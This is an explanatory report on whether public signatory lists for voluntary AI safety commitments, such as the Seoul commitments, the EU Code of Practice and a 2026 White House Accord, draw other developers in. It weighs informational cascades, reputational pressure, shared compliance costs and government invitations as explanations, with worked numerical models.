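# How public signatory counts affect other developers' decisions to join voluntary AI safety commitments

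## What a signatory list tells other companies

A voluntary AI safety commitment is a company's public promise to take certain precautions when it builds or releases artificial intelligence (AI) systems. No law requires the company to make this promise. A company might promise to test a model for dangerous abilities, protect it from theft, or let an outside auditor check its controls. Since 2023, governments have collected such promises from groups of companies and published the signatories' names. Governments have been most eager to sign up frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

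Publishing a list of signatories lets outsiders hold each company to its word. Officials also hope that it will encourage other companies to join. After 16 companies signed a set of commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British technology ministry claimed that these would "set a precedent for global standards on AI safety", according to a statement carried in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. It is hard to establish whether a published list changes what the remaining companies do, since companies can join for reasons unrelated to the list.

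### The main lists

Voluntary commitments relate to the law in different ways. The companies on the 2023 American list intend their promises to last until regulation on substantially the same issues comes into force, according to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*. The 2026 White House Accord on Super Intelligence is less definite about future regulation. Its signatories say that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, but commit themselves regardless. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* presents the code as one way for a company to show that it meets duties it already has under the EU's AI Act. A company that doesn't sign still has those duties and must prove compliance by other means.

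The drafters also vary. Independent experts wrote the European code in a process open to many interested parties, and the British and South Korean governments sponsored the Seoul text. The 2026 Accord began with Meta, whose chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, circulated the draft, according to press reports relayed by Stan (2026) in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*.

Sponsors publish signatures in different ways, which affects what readers notice first. The UK government opened its Seoul press release with the number of companies and stressed an "expanded list of signatories". The European Commission lists signatories on a web page and adds names as it confirms them. Infosecurity Magazine reported that President Donald Trump posted the Accord on his Truth Social platform with a page of signatures.

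| List | Date | Sponsor | What companies promise | First total | Latest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House voluntary commitments | July 2023 | US government | Eight promises, including adversarial testing, security for unreleased models and labels for AI-made audio and images | 7 | 16 (July 2024) |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | May 2024 | UK and South Korean governments | To publish a safety framework, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they cannot sufficiently mitigate | 16 | 20 (February 2025) |
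| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | July 2025 | European Commission | To follow set practices on transparency, copyright and safety | – | 21, plus xAI for one chapter (September 2026) |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | September 2026 | US government | Four layers of controls and audits, up to a committee of the board | 6 | 6 (December 2026) |

The European row has no first total because the Commission updates its list in place, so a company consulting the page can see who is on it now but not how fast it grew. The Seoul list last gained names on 7 February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The Accord had gained none by 3 December 2026, when administration officials met the same number of companies to set dates for the first audits, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord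 on Thursday* (2026).

### The total, the names and the absences

A company can learn from a signatory list how many developers have signed, which ones have, and which are missing.

The signatory count, meaning the published total rather than the names, is the easiest part of a list to put in a headline and the hardest to interpret. One difficulty is that neither the Accord's list nor the list for a separate European code on labeling AI-generated content gives the number of organizations that could have signed. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that more than 180 organizations signed the labeling code, about thirty times the Accord's total. But far more businesses make or use AI-generated content than train frontier models, so the labeling code isn't necessarily thirty times as attractive. Six signatures out of eight possible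 ones would be a stronger result than 180 out of several thousand.

A count also combines signatures that commit companies to different things. Where the 2023 American text mentions particular models, it applies only to generative models more powerful than the signing company's current best. For a frontier lab that means the next state-of-the-art system, while for a smaller firm it may mean a model well behind what its competitors already sell. The European code has a similar problem, since the Commission describes its safety and security chapter as relevant only to the small number of providers with the most advanced models. Many of the 21 signatories probably offer nothing to which that chapter now applies, so signing commits them to correspondingly little.

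A signature also isn't necessarily a new decision. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* noted that eight of the 16 companies at Seoul had already agreed, in November 2023, to give deeper access to their future models before release. A company that hadn't signed would have overestimated the growth in participation if it took all 16 to be newcomers.

The names give information that the total does not. The same article described the earlier list as Western-centric and pointed to newcomers such as the French company Mistral AI. The Seoul list also included a Chinese developer, Zhipu.ai. To another Chinese developer considering whether a British and Korean initiative was relevant to it, Zhipu's presence surely mattered more than the difference between 15 and 16. The names can also change while the total stays the same. Press reports in September 2026 listed Elon Musk as signing the Accord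 for his AI company xAI, but the White House statement in December listed SpaceX, another of his companies, instead, and the count remained six.

Absences are a different kind of evidence, because no sponsor publishes them and readers have to find them by comparing the list with their own idea of who should be on it. This was unusually easy with the Accord, since the signing followed a White House lunch with a known guest list. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* listed the attendees who had not signed, including Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos and the heads of the chipmaker AMD and the data-analysis company Palantir. It isn't clear that all of these absences are meaningful. The Accord addresses companies that train and deploy frontier models, which might explain AMD's absence, although Nvidia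 also makes chips and did sign.

A missing name can mean that the company refused, but it can also mean that nobody asked it to sign, that its lawyers are still reviewing the text, or that the sponsor has a backlog (the Commission warns that some signatories may not appear on its page immediately). Sometimes the company preferred another list. Microsoft was absent from the Accord in September. By November it had signed French president Emmanuel Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety, along with OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). Meta is missing from the European code but signed commitments in both Seoul and Washington. It would have been wrong to infer from a single list that either company was unwilling to make safety promises.

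A company cannot learn from any of these lists whether the signatories did what they promised. At the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let a British government institute test their models before release. Computer Weekly cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had yet to provide access. A rival deciding whether to match a promise would presumably care a good deal about whether others have kept it. The Accord may eventually be easier to check, because its signatories have accepted deadlines. They are to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and they aim to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027.

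### Signing after and signing because

Suppose firm A signs a commitment in June and firm B signs it in September. The list shows only that B signed after A. For policy, it matters whether B signed because A did, meaning that B would have signed later or not at all if A had stayed out. No list can establish this by itself, because it records only what firms did.

It is easy to mistake the order in which firms sign for evidence that one influenced the other. Suppose a government invites two firms, A and then B, and each has a 70 percent chance of accepting regardless of what the other does. Both sign in 49 percent of cases (0.7 × 0.7), and an observer could conclude that A influenced B. But B also signs in 70 percent of the cases in which A declined, so A's signature made no difference. If B instead signed 90 percent of the time after A had signed and 50 percent after A had declined, the 40-point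 gap would be a reason to suspect influence, but not proof. A minister who pressed both firms hard in some years and neither in others could produce the same gap even if B never considered what A did.

That minister is an example of a common cause, an outside event that makes several firms sign without their influencing one another. The White House lunch of 29 September 2026 may be a real case, since it could explain six signatures on one day even if no executive cared what the others did. The bandwagon effect, by contrast, makes a firm more willing to sign because others have signed. An example would be a lab that turned down the Seoul commitments when they had 16 signatories but changed its mind on seeing 20, when nothing else had changed.

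Reputational pressure is the loss of standing with customers, employees, the press or officials that a firm expects if it stays off a list, as when a newspaper headline singles out Microsoft and Amazon for leaving the White House without signing. It could contribute to a bandwagon, since a firm is more conspicuous as the last holdout than as one of many. But either can occur without the other. A lab's employees might demand that it sign a commitment nobody else has signed, and a lab might follow its rivals onto a list that the public has never heard of.

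The company under such pressure is a holdout, meaning one that could sign and that observers expect to sign, but that has not. Meta is a holdout from the European code, which is open to every provider of general-purpose models. Without the condition that observers expect a company to sign, the term would also cover many software businesses that could sign but that no one expects to.

There can also be a first-mover problem, in which no company signs first because signing benefits each one only once others have signed. If one lab alone promised to delay each release until an outside auditor had finished, it would lose customers to rivals that made no such promise, even if all of them would prefer that everyone waited.

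When one company's signature influences another's decision to sign, the cause could be the number of signatories or the particular name added. These effects are hard to separate because each new signatory changes both the count and the names. Comparing lists of equal length with different names would show the effect of the names. Tracking a list that grew only by companies that were not competitors, customers or partners of the deciding company, or otherwise of interest to it, would show the effect of the count. A lab might well sign a list of six that included its closest rival and ignore a list of twenty that did not. Recruiting small firms to raise the total would not persuade that lab to sign.

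Publishing the list of signatories can also have no effect. The companies that received the Accord's draft before the lunch had a chance to find out from one another who meant to sign, well before Trump posted the signatures. A published list can change a firm's decision only if the firm learns something new from it, or if the firm's customers, employees or regulators do and the firm cares what they think. The question is therefore whether a holdout would be more likely to sign, or would sign sooner, if it saw a higher published count while the invitations, the legal benefits and the identity of the important signatories stayed the same.

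There are three views on how a growing list of signatories affects other companies. The first is that it encourages them to join, because each signature makes signing look more normal and staying out more awkward. The second is that companies join for other reasons, such as a government's invitation or a legal advantage, and the list only records the result. The third is that a longer list can weaken the reason to join, because a company that stays out can benefit from the others' restraint without restraining itself (free-riding), or because joining a list that accepts everyone no longer sets a company apart.

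If the number of signatories rose from ten to twenty while invitations and laws stayed the same, a bandwagon effect should make the remaining companies more willing to sign, and free-riding should make them less willing. If common causes alone explain why companies sign, the rise should make no difference. The effect could also vary between companies, so the average might show no change even if some had become more willing to sign and others less.

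## The view that a growing list draws others in

Supporters of voluntary AI commitments often expect early signatures to lead to later ones. After seven American companies signed the White House commitments in July 2023, Nonnecke's *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer* (2023) credited the commitments with "rallying companies together under the banner of shared responsibility". *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety*, a statement by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, argued that the seven had shown how companies can accept more oversight "while remaining competitive". The British ministry similarly hoped that Seoul would set a precedent.

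None of these statements explains why a company outside the group would sign. It might learn from the signatures that the text is tolerable. As the list grows, staying out might do more damage to its reputation, or the promised precautions might become cheaper to take and harder to refuse. Or the company might have been willing all along to bear the cost if its rivals did too. Whether a sponsor should try to raise the total or recruit particular companies depends on which of these explanations applies.

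### Learning from rivals' lawyers

A company can't be sure what a commitment will require of it. A promise not to release a model whose risks the company "cannot sufficiently mitigate" could restrict it heavily or hardly at all, depending on how regulators, journalists and courts interpret that phrase. The company's own lawyers may misjudge this. If a rival signs, that is some evidence that the rival's lawyers examined the same wording and found it acceptable.

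*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) shows how people who treat others' choices as evidence can all make the wrong choice. In its example, a hundred diners choose in turn between two neighboring restaurants. They all start out believing that restaurant A has a 51 percent chance of being the better one, and each also has a private tip. The tips are equally reliable, and 99 of them favor restaurant B. The one diner whose tip favors A happens to choose first and goes to A. The second diner infers that the first had a tip for A, which cancels her own tip for B, so she falls back on the slight initial preference for A. She would have gone there whatever her tip, so the third diner learns nothing from her choice and reasons in the same way. All hundred end up at A, although their tips taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

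Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) named this pattern an informational cascade in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. In a cascade, decision-makers follow those who chose before them and disregard their own information. The model treats them as rational, with no desire to conform for its own sake.

To apply the model to a signatory list, suppose that a text is worth signing either for every company or for none, and that the two possibilities start out equally likely. Each company's lawyers are right about this two times in three. Companies decide one after another, and each sees the earlier decisions but not the legal advice behind them. If a company's evidence is evenly balanced, it follows its own lawyers, which is Banerjee's rule for ties.

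A favorable reading doubles the odds that the text is worth signing (2/3 divided by 1/3), and an unfavorable reading halves them. If the first company signs, the others infer that its lawyers read the text favorably, and the odds go from 1:1 to 2:1. If the second company's lawyers read it unfavorably, the odds return to 1:1 and the company declines. So if the second company signs, its lawyers must also have read the text favorably, and the odds rise to 4:1. If the third company's lawyers then advise against signing, the odds halve to 2:1. That still leaves a two-thirds chance that the text is worth signing, so the company signs against its lawyers' advice.

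| Signatures so far (no refusals) | Chance the text is worth signing, before the next company's own reading | After a favorable reading | After an unfavorable reading | Decision after an unfavorable reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 67% | 33% | Decline |
| 1 | 67% | 80% | 50% | Decline |
| 2 | 80% | 89% | 67% | Sign |
| 3 | 80% | 89% | 67% | Sign |
| 15 | 80% | 89% | 67% | Sign |

The percentages stop changing after the second signature because the third company would sign whatever its lawyers thought, so its signature and all later ones add no information. The result doesn't depend on the rule for ties. Bikhchandani and his coauthors assume that an undecided company tosses a coin, which makes the second signature weaker evidence, but the third company still puts the chance at 5/9 after an unfavorable reading and signs.

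A long list can therefore greatly overstate the evidence behind it. If 16 companies had each followed their own lawyers and all had signed, the odds that the text was worth signing would be 65,536 to 1, but in a cascade they are 4 to 1. If the text is not worth signing, there is a 1 in 9 chance that the first two companies both get favorable readings and start a cascade anyway. Jackson State University (2015) notes in lecture slides on the model that having many participants doesn't reduce this risk. The chance rises to 1 in 5 when we include cases where the first companies' readings cancel out and a later pair starts the cascade. Following the others is still sensible for each company, since a late one chooses correctly 80 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent if it relied on its lawyers alone.

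The calculation assumes that each early signature reflects a separate judgment, which is doubtful for companies that a sponsor recruited together. Suppose the first two signatories relied on one shared legal opinion. Their signatures then count as a single favorable reading, so the odds are 2:1 rather than 4:1, and a third company with unfavorable advice is back at 1:1 and declines. The result would be the same if six or sixteen signatories had relied on that opinion. Nonnecke points out that four of the seven companies on the 2023 American list had formed an industry forum on frontier model safety within days of the list's publication. Companies that close may well have discussed the text together before signing, in which case their signatures were not independent opinions. And if a company signed to please a minister, its signature is evidence about the minister's influence, not about the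 text.

A signatory list also leaves out refusals. In the 1992 model, a company doesn't need the full history if it knows how many others signed minus how many declined, but no sponsor publishes the number that declined. Guarino, Harmgart and Huck (2011), in *Aggregate information cascades*, adapted the model to this situation. Each decider sees only how many others have joined, and doesn't know how many have had the chance to. Cavatorta, Guarino and Huck (2024), in *Social Learning with Partial and Aggregate Information*, mention petitions as an example and calculate when someone with an unfavorable signal should join anyway. If signals are right 70 percent of the time, that person should join after two others have joined in a group of three, after four in a group of ten, and after seven in a group of 19.

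This version gives long lists more influence. A company that doesn't know its place in the order of decisions should treat every additional name as evidence in the text's favor, because a high total is more likely if the text is worth signing. In the group of 19, someone with an unfavorable signal should put the odds that it is worth signing at about 1.5 to 1 after seven others have joined and 161 to 1 after 18. An empty list should never deter a company whose own lawyers approve, since it might only mean that nobody has considered the text yet, though participants in the laboratory were more cautious than this. But frontier labs are few and often know which of their rivals a government has approached, so the 1992 model, in which later names add no information, seems closer to their position.

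When some companies are better informed than others, who has signed can matter more than how many have. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) calls the better-informed deciders "fashion leaders". Suppose the first signatory's lawyers are right three times in four, and other companies' lawyers two times in three. The first signature alone then raises the odds that the text is worth signing to 3:1. A second company whose lawyers advise against signing would still put the chance at 60 percent, and sign. One signature from a lab known for careful legal work could therefore lead others to sign against their own lawyers' advice, where it would otherwise take two. Companies would also stop learning from each other's decisions sooner. According to the same survey, the judges of the ancient Hebrew high court voted in inverse order of seniority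 to avoid this problem.

The view that a growing list draws others in assumes that signing is equally worthwhile for every developer, which is its weakest assumption when applied to AI companies. In *Global AI tech companies unite in historic safety commitments for AI Development* (2024), the chief scientist of the security company NCC Group thought that the main terms agreed at Seoul matched what most frontier companies were already doing. If so, their signatures showed that the text required little change from companies that already complied. A developer without a safety team, or one that lets anyone download its models, couldn't conclude that it would also have little to change.

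A single piece of bad news can also break a cascade. In the worked example, suppose a signatory reveals that the text has exposed it to unexpected lawsuits, and that this news is as informative as one unfavorable legal reading. The odds fall from 4:1 to 2:1, and the next company with unfavorable advice declines, however long the list is. If companies kept signing at the same rate after such news, they probably weren't relying on the list for information. Evidence that late signatories spent as long on legal review as early ones, or that holdouts said they understood the text and disliked it, would also count against this mechanism.

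### The reputational cost of staying out

A company that fully understands a commitment and dislikes it might still sign to avoid attention. Suppose journalists expect ten labs to sign. If only two have signed, a lab that hasn't is one of eight and can reasonably say it is still reviewing the commitment. Once nine have signed, a reporter can easily single out the last lab, and customers, employees, investors and regulators can notice its absence too.

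On this view, the number of signatories matters only relative to how many companies outsiders expect to sign. Who has signed also matters, because people compare a company with its peers. A lab whose three closest competitors have all signed will look out of place even if the list is short.

The pressure probably varies between developers. Pring (2022), in *Who Needs To Be Seen To Be Green?*, a working paper on how firms respond to climate change, argues that the reputational pressure on a firm depends partly on who its main customers are. A developer whose chatbot has millions of users may have more to fear from critical press coverage than one that sells models to a few manufacturers, although large business customers can also ask awkward questions. Wildeford (2025), in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, believes that companies take the reputational stakes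 of their promises seriously, but adds that this depends on governments and the public paying attention.

Companies that have already signed may add to the pressure, because they can suffer for a rival's mistakes. The management scholars Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett argued in 2002 that the firms in an industry share a "reputation commons". Outsiders often can't tell careful firms from careless ones, so they judge them together, and an accident at one firm damages them all. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) cites an earlier study which found that when Ford or Chrysler recalled vehicles, General Motors lost more market value than the recalling company did.

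Their main case is the chemical industry. In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Insurers became reluctant to cover chemical operations, even harmless ones. American producers responded with a voluntary program called Responsible Care because, as a vice president of Dow Chemical later explained, "if another company had an accident, all of us would be hurt". Barnett and King tracked the share prices of firms with chemical operations after 92 industrial accidents between 1980 and 2000. An accident at one firm hurt the other firms' share prices more after Bhopal than before it, and the effect shrank once Responsible Care existed. The program seemed to work by limiting how much accidents at participating firms hurt the rest of the industry.

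If AI companies share a reputation in this way, a signatory would want its rivals to sign too, especially the rival most likely to cause an accident. *Weak links and the management of reputational interdependencies*, which studies European chlorine producers, describes industry reputation as increasingly a "weak link" good, whose quality depends on the worst contributor. Twenty careful signatories would then gain more from recruiting one reckless lab than from recruiting ten other careful ones.

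Shared reputation gives signatories a reason to recruit the reckless lab, but it does not give the lab a reason to sign, because Barnett and King's result implies that a program's benefits can reach firms outside it. Shared reputation can therefore produce new signatures only if existing signatories act on it, for example by making membership of a trade body conditional on signing, as the American chemical producers did from 1990, or by asking officials to press the holdout. A growing list would help because more companies would have a reason to apply this pressure and fewer holdouts would remain.

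Conformity from reputational pressure should also be harder to break than a cascade. Bikhchandani and colleagues observe that when people conform to avoid penalties, the conformity becomes more robust as more people join, whereas a long cascade is no harder to break than a short one. If bad news about a text stopped new signatures on a short list but not on a nearly complete one, that would suggest pressure rather than learning.

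The pressure to sign should be greatest on the last few holdouts, so the view is weaker if they stay out for a long time without visible harm. Meta's continued absence from the European code is some evidence against it, since few companies are more conspicuous. Evidence that companies with no public profile signed as readily as famous ones, or that holdouts lost no more customers or staff than signatories did, would also weaken the view.

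### Cheaper precautions and harder refusals

The first company to promise an outside audit of a frontier model has to work out what the audit should cover, find someone able to do it and negotiate access to confidential systems. By the time a tenth company makes the same promise, it can hire an experienced auditor and copy much of the contract. Any precaution with a large fixed cost also becomes cheaper per company as more adopt it. For example, if designing a suitable test hypothetically cost $6 million and the companies using it split the bill, each would pay $2 million if there were three of them and $500,000 if there were twelve.

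Companies also learn from one another's published documents. Wildeford reports that around the time of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 released frameworks for managing the risks of their most advanced models, and Google DeepMind updated its own. A developer that started writing a framework after that had several examples to adapt. Nonnecke expects commitments to share information about risks to save developers further effort. A weakness that one lab finds in its own system may well exist in another's, so belonging to a group that shares such findings should become more useful as the group grows.

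Refusing should also become harder as more developers sign. It is much easier for a lab to call a precaution impractical when nobody takes it than when eight competitors take it and still release products. Refusing may also carry legal risk, because courts often look at what similar companies do when deciding whether a company was negligent. Wildeford argues that a safety practice can become the accepted standard once experts generally endorse it and it is common in the industry, even if not universal. A company that had skipped the practice would then be in a worse position if sued over an accident.

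The total number of signatories matters more in this mechanism than in the other three, because each company's share of the fixed costs falls as more companies join, and a practice becomes common when many adopt it. Which companies sign still matters somewhat. A court deciding what a frontier lab should have done would presumably be more interested in other frontier labs than in small firms that adapt existing models. An audit designed for a company that keeps its models on its own servers may be of little use to one that publishes them.

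Companies lower the costs and change the legal standard by carrying out the commitments, though, not by signing them. If 20 companies promise to test their models and only five do, others have only five companies' experience to learn from, and a court has no common practice to cite. A company might also adopt every precaution in the commitments because it has become cheap and expected, yet never sign. A researcher who counted only signatures would then wrongly conclude that the list had no influence on that company.

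If the work of earlier signatories makes compliance cheaper for later ones, late signatories should reuse existing tests, auditors and documents, and they should sign soonest where the fixed costs are largest. The case for this explanation would be weaker if each company still built its own system from scratch, or if companies signed just as quickly before anyone had carried out the commitments as afterwards. The 16 companies that signed at Seoul did so before the commitments had produced any shared practice, so cheaper compliance can't explain their decisions, though it might help explain the four that joined later.

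### Restraint on condition that rivals show it too

Even a test that costs little money can put a developer behind if a rival releases its model while the test is still running. Wildeford describes AI companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma. All would benefit from the public trust and lower risk that strong safety practices bring, but a company that cuts corners while the others are careful gains speed and market share. Each therefore has a reason to cut corners, and they can all end up worse off.

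The view that a growing list draws others in relies on conditional cooperation, which means being willing to exercise restraint if others do too. A lab might cooperate conditionally because its leaders care about safety but won't sacrifice the company for it, or because it expects its rivals to abandon their own restraint if it cheats. In a strict prisoner's dilemma played once, a growing list wouldn't draw others in, because a lab would do best by cutting corners even if all its rivals had promised restraint and meant it.

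Suppose a hypothetical lab has five rivals. Signing would bring it benefits worth 4 units, such as fewer accidents and easier hiring, but it would have to spend 2 units on testing. It would also lose 1 unit of sales to each rival that hasn't signed. If no rivals have signed, signing would leave the lab 3 units worse off (4 − 2 − 5), so it refuses. If three have signed, it would break even, and if four have, it would gain 1 unit, so it signs. The lab's threshold, the number of other signatories it needs to see before signing, is therefore four.

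Now suppose that the same 5 units would all go to one rival, whose product is the closest substitute. The lab loses 3 units by signing without that rival and gains 2 by signing with it, whatever the other four do. Its decision now depends on which company signs rather than how many do. This second case seems more realistic for frontier labs, which don't all compete equally with one another. The total number of signatories would be a good guide only if customers would spread evenly among the companies that stayed out.

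Research on shared natural resources offers some support for the idea that people will restrain themselves voluntarily. Barnett and King recount how influential scholars once expected voluntary restraint to fail because each participant could gain by defecting. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom then documented communities that had protected fisheries, forests and groundwater through their own rules. They succeeded when the people involved could negotiate the rules, see whether others followed them and enforce them. An AI signatory list falls well short of these conditions because it shows who has promised but may reveal little about who has complied, as the delays in giving British testers access to models suggested.

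Some people in the industry hope for a "race to the top," a phrase Anthropic has used for the idea that a lab can push its competitors to adopt a precaution by visibly adopting it first, so that companies compete on safety as they already do on price and ability. A conditional cooperator sees restraint as a handicap that it will accept if its rivals do, whereas in a race to the top, restraint attracts customers and talented staff, and rivals copy it to win them back. A company would then have a reason to sign early, and perhaps to promise more than the text requires.

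A race to the top depends more on a respected leader than on a long list of signatories. Competitors have to believe that the leader gains something by being careful, and many obscure signatories wouldn't persuade them of that. The argument is most plausible for precautions that customers can see and value, such as protection against data theft, and less plausible for a long delay before release, during which a rival can sell a better model. Anthropic's 2026 decision to make a pause in development depend partly on its lead over competitors looks more like conditional cooperation than a race to the top.

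A race to the top and conditional cooperation predict different behavior. If labs are racing to the top, later signatories should match or exceed the strictest promises already made, even while some rivals stay out. Conditional cooperators should wait for their closest competitors, sign soon after them and loosen their promises if those competitors leave. A lab that signed while its main rival was still refusing would be evidence against conditional cooperation, at least if the promise was burdensome. A lab that stayed out after every important competitor had joined and complied would be evidence against both ideas. Companies' statements about their motives are weaker evidence, since a company can mention other signatories without having been influenced by them. Google may have done this in 2025 when it said it was joining other companies in signing the European code.

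## Government invitations and legal benefits as the real cause

A list of signatories can grow for years without influencing anyone's decision to join. Suppose an official calls ten companies and seven agree to sign. Their names appear at different times as each company's lawyers finish their review, so an observer might think the early signatories influenced the later ones. On the second view of these lists, the companies signed because of the official's calls, and an approaching deadline or a legal advantage could have the same effect.

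### What a government can offer

A government could make the list of signatories irrelevant to the hypothetical lab with five rivals, which would otherwise sign only once four of them had. Suppose the government gives signatories an advantage worth another 4 units, such as easier access to public contracts. The lab would then come out 1 unit ahead even if it signed alone (8 units of benefits, less 2 for testing and 5 in lost sales), so it wouldn't need to know who else had signed. An advantage worth only 2 units would lower its threshold from four other signatories to two.

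The lab also gains from signing, no matter how many rivals refuse, if the text commits it only to what it already does. Signing then requires no extra testing and loses no sales, so the lab gains 4 units. Similarly, the European code gives a company that signs an easier way to prove compliance, whether or not others have signed.

Companies may also sign to avoid stricter laws or legal action. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that in autumn 2026 American AI developers faced new state laws, private lawsuits and the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress with many of the same measures as the White House Accord. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, was investigating several of them. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, an opinion piece, argues that the Accord's signatories stood to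 gain if Congress later turned it into law, because they would have written the rules and would already comply, while smaller developers would have to pay to comply. The piece offers no evidence that any executive reasoned this way, but the incentive it describes would exist even if no company cared what the others thought.

The clearest recent example of companies agreeing to something because a government asked is an arrangement for testing models before their release. President Trump ordered officials to create it in an executive order of 1 June 2026, a date inferred from *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026). On 4 August the administration presented the arrangement at a White House meeting with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that those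 present agreed to it. A developer can voluntarily give the government a qualifying model for up to 30 days before launch. Reports described qualifying models as closed-source ones with state-of-the-art abilities that present national security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that nobody had clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk".

These companies agreed at one meeting, and the administration did not plan to publish even the framework, so no earlier public list can have persuaded them. They may also have felt they had little choice. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Smaller labs and those with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, worried that customers would prefer models that seemed to have government approval. If these critics are right, a developer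 benefits from taking part regardless of how many others do.

The companies could still see which others were taking part, and each may have found it easier to agree because its rivals were agreeing. Their unanimous agreement therefore doesn't show whether the government's invitation or their rivals' participation led them to join.

### The reflection problem

A researcher who sees similar firms make the same choice can't tell from this alone whether they influenced one another. In 1993, the economist Charles Manski called this the reflection problem. He compared it to watching a person and their mirror image move together. An observer who knew nothing about mirrors couldn't tell from the movements alone whether the image caused the person to move or reflected them.

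Manski distinguished the influence of other people's behavior from two similar effects. First, people may respond to what others in their group are like, regardless of what those others do. For example, a lab might be more willing to sign because its rivals have trained many safety staff it can hire, whether or not those rivals sign. Second, members of a group may behave alike because they were already similar or because they face the same circumstances, such as pressure from the same minister.

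A simple version of his model shows why the totals can't settle the question. Suppose that in a large group of similar firms, each firm's chance of signing is

*p = a + bg + cm*

Here *g* is 1 if the government invites the firm and 0 otherwise, and *m* is the share of all firms that sign. The number *a* is the chance of signing with no invitation and no other signatories, *b* is the direct effect of an invitation, and *c* is how strongly firms influence one another. If the government invites every firm, they all have the same chance *p* of signing, so *m* equals *p* and the equation becomes *p* = (*a* + *b*) / (1 − *c*).

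In one hypothetical industry, firms ignore each other (*a* = 0.10, *b* = 0.60, *c* = 0). In another, invitations have half the direct effect, but firms also respond to one another (*a* = 0.05, *b* = 0.30, *c* = 0.50).

| Situation | Share signing if firms ignore each other | Share signing if firms influence each other |
|---|---|---|
| The government invites nobody | 10% | 10% |
| The government invites everybody | 70% | 70% |
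| The government invites half the firms: all firms | 40% | 40% |
| The government invites half the firms: invited firms | 70% | 55% |
| The government invites half the firms: uninvited firms | 10% | 25% |
| The government invites everybody, but each firm believes that no other will sign | 70% | 35% |

The two industries produce the same number of signatories whether the government invites no firms, half of them or all of them, so a researcher with only the published counts could not tell the industries apart. Knowing which firms the government invited would reveal the difference, because influence spreads some of the effect of an invitation to uninvited firms.

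A sponsor that let every firm believe it would be signing alone would lose half of the signatures it could otherwise expect in the second industry, but none in the first. In the first industry, publishing the list would do nothing to bring firms in.

The match is this exact only because the model makes influence proportional to the share of firms that sign. If labs had thresholds instead, as in the earlier example, signatures might come in sudden jumps that would reveal the influence. But a minister's deadline also produces such jumps, and with a few lists and at most a few dozen firms, there would be little data to distinguish the two causes.

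### Evidence that would separate influence from a common cause

Staggered invitations would help separate the effect of government invitations from the influence of other signatories. Suppose a government invites half the firms in March and the other half in September. If firms ignore each other, the share of the September group that has signed should stay at 10 percent until its own invitations arrive. If firms influence each other, that share should already rise to 25 percent in the spring. Influence would also raise the March group's share from 55 to 70 percent in the autumn, when nothing about its own invitations had changed. The comparison fails if the September group knows that its turn is coming, or if officials first invite the companies they expect to accept.

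Firms that the government never invites can serve the same purpose for longer, as long as the reason for leaving them out is unrelated to their willingness to sign. In practice, the two are often related. The August testing framework appears to leave out open-weight models, so a developer that makes only those models and hasn't joined may not be eligible.

A sponsor could also collect signatures secretly and publish them after the deadline. If as many companies signed as under an open list, the open list probably had little influence. But the counts could also match because firms correctly guessed what their rivals would do and acted as if they had seen the list. In the second industry, 35 percent of firms sign if each expects no others to sign, but 70 percent sign if each expects 70 percent of the others to. Frontier labs would probably guess well because they have few rivals and constantly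 hire from one another.

The most informative case might be a foreign developer that competes with American labs but sells nothing to the American government and has little to fear from its regulators. Such a company would have few government-related reasons to sign White House commitments. If it signed soon after its closest competitors, their influence would be the likelier explanation. Researchers would still need to check whether its own government had asked for something similar, as France's president did with the Paris Call that Mistral signed.

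### How the White House Accord came about

The Accord of September 2026 is a useful test case because reporters quickly found out who had drafted it and how the draft reached other companies. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026), published by the news site Semafor, broke the story. Its sources were unnamed, but *Zuckerberg drafted Trump’s AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn’t sign* (Stan, 2026) reports that two further sources confirmed Semafor's account and that five people familiar with the meeting gave Politico a similar one. Meta declined to comment to Politico.

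NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact With Trump* (2026) reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson discussed concerns about AI regulation while seated together at a state dinner for Chinese President Xi Jinping, in the week before the White House lunch. Zuckerberg then spoke to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about principles that the major AI companies could agree on before they next met Trump. He sent a draft to other executives ahead of the lunch, and Huang helped win their companies' support. Two of Politico's sources said that Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text.

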